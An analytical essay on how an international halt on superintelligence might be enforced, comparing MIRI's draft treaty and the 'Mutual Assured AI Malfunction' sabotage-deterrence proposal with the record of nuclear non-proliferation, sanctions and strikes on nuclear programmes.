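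Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons hope it will gradually make having them shameful. A similar treaty on superintelligence might have a better chance of creating that stigma because no army depends on superintelligence yet, but it would still bind only the countries that joined.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has come much closer to including every country. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* counts 191 parties, including North Korea, which says it has left. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

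Countries that stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced penalties, but these were applied inconsistently. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to tighten their rules, and most later refused to supply countries that did not accept full inspection. In 2008 the group exempted India, largely because the United States wanted a closer partnership with it. The United States treated Pakistan even less consistently. It cut off aid in 1979, resumed it to get Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, cut it off again in 1990, and resumed it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both countries learned that they could keep their weapons and wait until the great powers wanted something else from them.

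The NPT is a success by most standards even though a few countries got round it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and there are nine today. A ban on superintelligence could not tolerate nine exceptions, or perhaps even one. Suppose that ten countries could build a superintelligence and that each had a 95% chance of holding back for the whole length of a halt. The chance that all ten would do so is:

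0.95^10 = 60%

### The right to leave

Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member itself decides whether that has happened. Governments insist on such a clause, and fewer would sign without it, because they will not promise to keep a treaty if doing so might destroy them.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after international inspectors demanded to see two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect and then negotiated a deal with the United States. When that deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its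 notice ten years earlier. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

The NPT did not require North Korea to hand back anything it had acquired as a member. The country kept its reactor and plutonium, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop the programme. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them.

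The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows how fear of an outsider can lead members to leave an agreement. Russia never joined, and in 2025 five of its neighbours, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. The five left because the ban bound them but not the country they expected to have to fight, and none of them accused another member of cheating. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a country at war stays bound until the war ends. It instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this.

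New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country withdrawing. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had already used. A treaty with an end date lapses unless both sides act to replace it, and the two governments were barely negotiating by the time New START expired.

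### Leaving a halt on AI

MIRI's draft has no end date, and it would make leaving harder than any of these treaties did.

| Agreement | Notice | Reason a departing state must give | What it must give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Threat to supreme interests | Nothing |
| Landmine treaty | 6 months, or longer if it is at war | A full explanation | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Threat to supreme interests | Nothing |
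| New START (expired) | 3 months | Threat to supreme interests | Nothing |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | Threat to supreme interests | Its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

During the year of notice, a departing country would have to move its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still be open to attack if it tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

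The withdrawal terms would work on a country that wanted to leave for a reason such as the cost of inspections. A country that wanted to leave to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to surrender its chips first. It could announce its departure, expel the inspectors and start training the same day. By the earlier calculation, one forbidden training run would take 23 days, so a year's notice protects other countries only if the departing government honours it. The clause requiring it to surrender its chips would still have some value, because a refusal would give other countries a clear warning.

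Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as precedent for acting against a country that has left. But the Security Council passed that resolution under its UN Charter authority over North Korea, so it is a poor precedent for letting one former partner bomb another. A country that had left would also no longer be bound by its promise to treat such an attack as legitimate, and it could invoke the Charter's ban on force like any other country.

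Technical measures might restrain a country that leaves an agreement better than promises would. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. Chips could also be made to require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or the most important data centres could be located in third countries. Each measure would slow a breakout, but it would also let a rival shut down hospitals and banks that had come to rely on the same chips, perhaps during a dispute unrelated to AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that risk soon.

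### Why non-proliferation has done better

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, while all other members had to do without them. The two superpowers drafted much of the treaty together during the Cold War, because each wanted fewer nuclear-armed countries in the world and neither had to give up any warheads.

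The great powers also had the means to enforce nuclear non-proliferation. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to stop work towards a bomb. No country had similar leverage over the United States. The arrangement has caused lasting resentment, and other countries wrote the 2017 prohibition treaty partly out of frustration that the nuclear powers had not disarmed.

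An arrangement like nuclear non-proliferation might be possible for some uses of AI. The political scientist James Fearon suggests that the leading AI powers may share an interest in keeping AI-designed germs and poisons from individuals and small groups (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania). He warns that this would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because scientists would lose a great deal from restrictions and forbidden work would be difficult to spot. Even if it worked, the leading countries would still be free to build more capable AI.

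American controls on chip exports are a form of unilateral non-proliferation. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It does not need China's consent because it regulates its own companies and foreign ones that use American technology.

At first the controls covered the movement of chips but not their rental. A Chinese company could, for example, train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), the Commerce Department now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A treaty would have to close the same gap. MIRI's draft does so by holding every country responsible for its part of a forbidden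 project, even if one hosts the chips and another employs the engineer who operates them remotely.

The NPT offered help with nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and some assurance that their neighbours would give them up too. The chip controls may slow China's AI development, but they give China no comparable reason to stop, and American companies continue to train larger models. China has responded to the controls by investing in its own chips and restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need.

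### Punishing a cheat

A country that cheats on a treaty it has joined is breaking a commitment, which makes it easier for other countries to justify a response, but they must first establish what happened. Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then calls for an inspection, inspectors must have access within 24 hours. The process could therefore take about a week, quick enough to interrupt a 23-day training run if someone noticed it early.

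However, the council can order such an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposed a council of 15 that could approve inspections by majority vote. That arrangement would be more likely to catch a great power cheating, which would make great powers less likely to sign the treaty.

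If a violation is clear, MIRI proposes that governments begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Past efforts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons suggest what to expect from measures short of open force.

| Measure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits | Exporters restrict nuclear trade with India after 1974 | India keeps its weapons and wins an exemption in 2008 |
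| Sanctions | The Security Council punishes North Korea from 2006 | North Korea carries out five more nuclear tests |
| Sanctions, with relief on offer | Iran accepts limits in 2015 | Iran gives up about 98% of its enriched uranium; the United States leaves the deal in 2018 |
| Sabotage | The Stuxnet computer worm damages Iranian centrifuges around 2010 | Iran replaces them and goes on enriching |

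Sanctions worked best when the target could end them by complying. Iran kept to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal for more than a year after the United States withdrew, then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. An AI treaty would also need to offer relief from sanctions in return for compliance, and the governments making that offer would have to honor it even after an election.

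Sanctions also take years to hurt. A government that expected to finish a superintelligence within months might reasonably expect never to feel them.

### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said it acted in self-defence because Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Most international lawyers agreed, because self-defence requires an attack that has happened or, on a common but disputed view, is about to happen, and an Iraqi bomb was years away at best.

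Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but it probably made Saddam Hussein want a bomb more. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had no settled weapons programme before the raid and began a secret one afterwards. Iraq switched from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was easier to hide, and the programme employed thousands of people by the 1991 Gulf War. The war and the inspections that followed ended it.

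Israel had more success in Syria. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret, apparently with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, did not rebuild it, and drew little international sympathy. The programme was an unusually good target because it depended on one building and a foreign supplier.

Iran's programme was larger and more scattered. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American aircraft struck the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and two other sites. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the programme had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the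 attacks, inspectors could not confirm where this uranium was.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time attacking far more than nuclear sites. The next steps for nuclear verification were still in dispute when American and Iranian negotiators met in Switzerland in June. Arete News reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency has since said it lost "continuity of knowledge" over Iran's enriched uranium, meaning it can no longer account for the material from one inspection to the next. Iran says the war made inspections impossible.

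Many international lawyers considered the attacks of both years illegal, for much the same reason as the attack on Osirak. Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors, but nobody had shown that it was about to attack. Defenders of the American strikes in 2025 replied that Israel and Iran were already at war and that the United States was helping an ally defend itself.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* overstates the success of the June 2025 strike when it cites it as evidence that enforcement by force "has worked before". The bombing destroyed buildings and machines, but within a year there was a second war, and the inspectors had lost track of the most dangerous material. Model weights would be much harder to keep track of than uranium. An attacker could destroy a data centre and never learn whether somebody had already copied the weights to another one.

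### Force in MIRI's draft

Article XII of MIRI's draft allows "Protective Actions" against any country, member or not, that is working towards a superintelligence or is about to start. They include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacking government must have credible evidence, treat force as a last resort and keep it proportionate. It must publicly name its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not take territory or overthrow the other government. Members promise not to retaliate.

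Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and because a government that knows the consequences is less likely to incur them by mistake. Written limits might also restrain an attacker that would otherwise act without limits.

The main weakness is that the article lets a single government decide to attack, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. After the dispute over Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003, few countries would want to rely on one government's claim to have credible evidence. A government could also use the article as cover for crippling a competitor. The council could call for sanctions against the attacker, but it probably would not if the attacker were the United States or China.

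The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and argues that the speed of the threat may require acting first. Lawyers who rejected that argument when the target was a reactor would probably reject it when the target is a training run, unless they accepted that the run might kill everyone within weeks.

### Nuclear-armed countries

Israel and the United States bombed reactors and enrichment plants in countries that had no nuclear weapons, but they have been much more careful with other countries. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note, but did not, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but held back, largely because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. An attack would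 be even more dangerous now that North Korea has nuclear weapons.

Fearon does not expect advanced AI to change this. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once, without having rehearsed against the actual targets. The defender could move its weapons, use decoys or smuggle a bomb in by sea. Fearon concludes that a nuclear-armed country can respond to coercion over any sufficiently important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war.

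If so, nuclear weapons would make it safer for a government to stop first. They would equally protect one that refused to stop.

Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to destroy or damage nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. So the United States or China might get away with damaging a few of the other's data centres, particularly in secret. But stopping all of a great power's AI development would take a far larger campaign, and the target would have to choose between fighting back and giving up what it saw as its future security.

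Economic pressure would not be much easier. When the United States raised tariffs on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which are used in products such as cars and missiles. By the end of October, the two governments had agreed to a truce.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect most governments to stop developing AI out of fear for their own survival, and any holdout to face a coalition that might include the United States, China and Russia. They accept that enforcement might lead to war. Such a coalition would be formidable against a smaller country, but it offers no help if the holdout is the United States or China.

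### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that the great powers can restrain each other without first agreeing to a halt. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and a treaty without enforcement would not hold. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner control over everyone else.

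The threats would escalate in steps. A government might start by spying on a project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres with computer worms, then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The most clearly defined trigger is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks's term for thousands of AIs doing AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to want this kind of sabotage anyway, and hope that clear warnings and agreed inspections will make the sabotage less likely to start a war.

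The proposal suits a world of sovereign states better than a treaty does, because no state has to consent to it. Its critics mostly doubt that the threat would work.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the most famous attack of this kind, probably reached only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. If a similar attack disabled 11% of a data centre's chips, a 100-day training run would take:

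100 ÷ 0.89 = 112 days

In the war games that MIRI's analyst had taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both teams continued their projects at a slower pace. These were only games, and there were few of them.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different objection. A country whose project is sabotaged loses the project, but it would also have lost it by halting, so it may as well try. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a government and the attempt costs 5. These numbers are hypothetical. If *q* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the threat deters only if:

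(1 − *q*) × 100 ≤ 5

*q* ≥ 95%

Now suppose that the rivals also impose a punishment worth 50 whenever they sabotage the project:

(1 − *q*) × 100 ≤ 5 + *q* × 50

*q* ≥ 63%

Punishment makes an unreliable threat effective, but it means attacking something besides the AI project, which increases the danger of war. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that sabotage can be useful without being decisive. A government that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is poor. This is a fair answer to the claim that sabotage achieves nothing, but delaying a superintelligence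 for a few years is a much more modest goal than a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain time until countries can build something more stable.

### Where to draw the line

A threat works only if the other side knows what will trigger it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast AI with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI takes over research gradually, and no single step may look worth a war. MIRI adds that a recursion might finish before anyone outside noticed it. Governments could demand inspections to detect one early, but they would have to back the demand with threats about activity they could not yet observe.

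Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts give a recursion months or years to produce a superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits. Their example is that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the power grid. The comparison is weaker than they think because a blackout is obvious when it happens, whereas a recursion would take place inside a data centre that looked much the same from above.

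MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and its draft treaty does roughly this. An undeclared cluster is far easier to recognise than an AI that has begun to do research by itself. But governments would have to give up much more AI and threaten force over activity that is still harmless.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, questions whether China would want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs, then steal the results and put them to use faster. Sabotage would then be counterproductive. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken report that a rival was about to succeed could provoke an attack as easily as a true one.

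*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that AI projects under this kind of regime would need enough security to keep criminals from stealing models, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch and disrupt them. That range is narrow, and companies have strong reasons to make their projects more secure than it allows. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security ever defeated covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

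Some American strategists propose making the AI industry more resilient to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend enough resilience that an attack would not be worthwhile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both approaches would lower the risk of a war over data centres. They would also make it harder to stop a country that had decided to build a superintelligence, because the same defences would protect lawful and forbidden data centres equally well.
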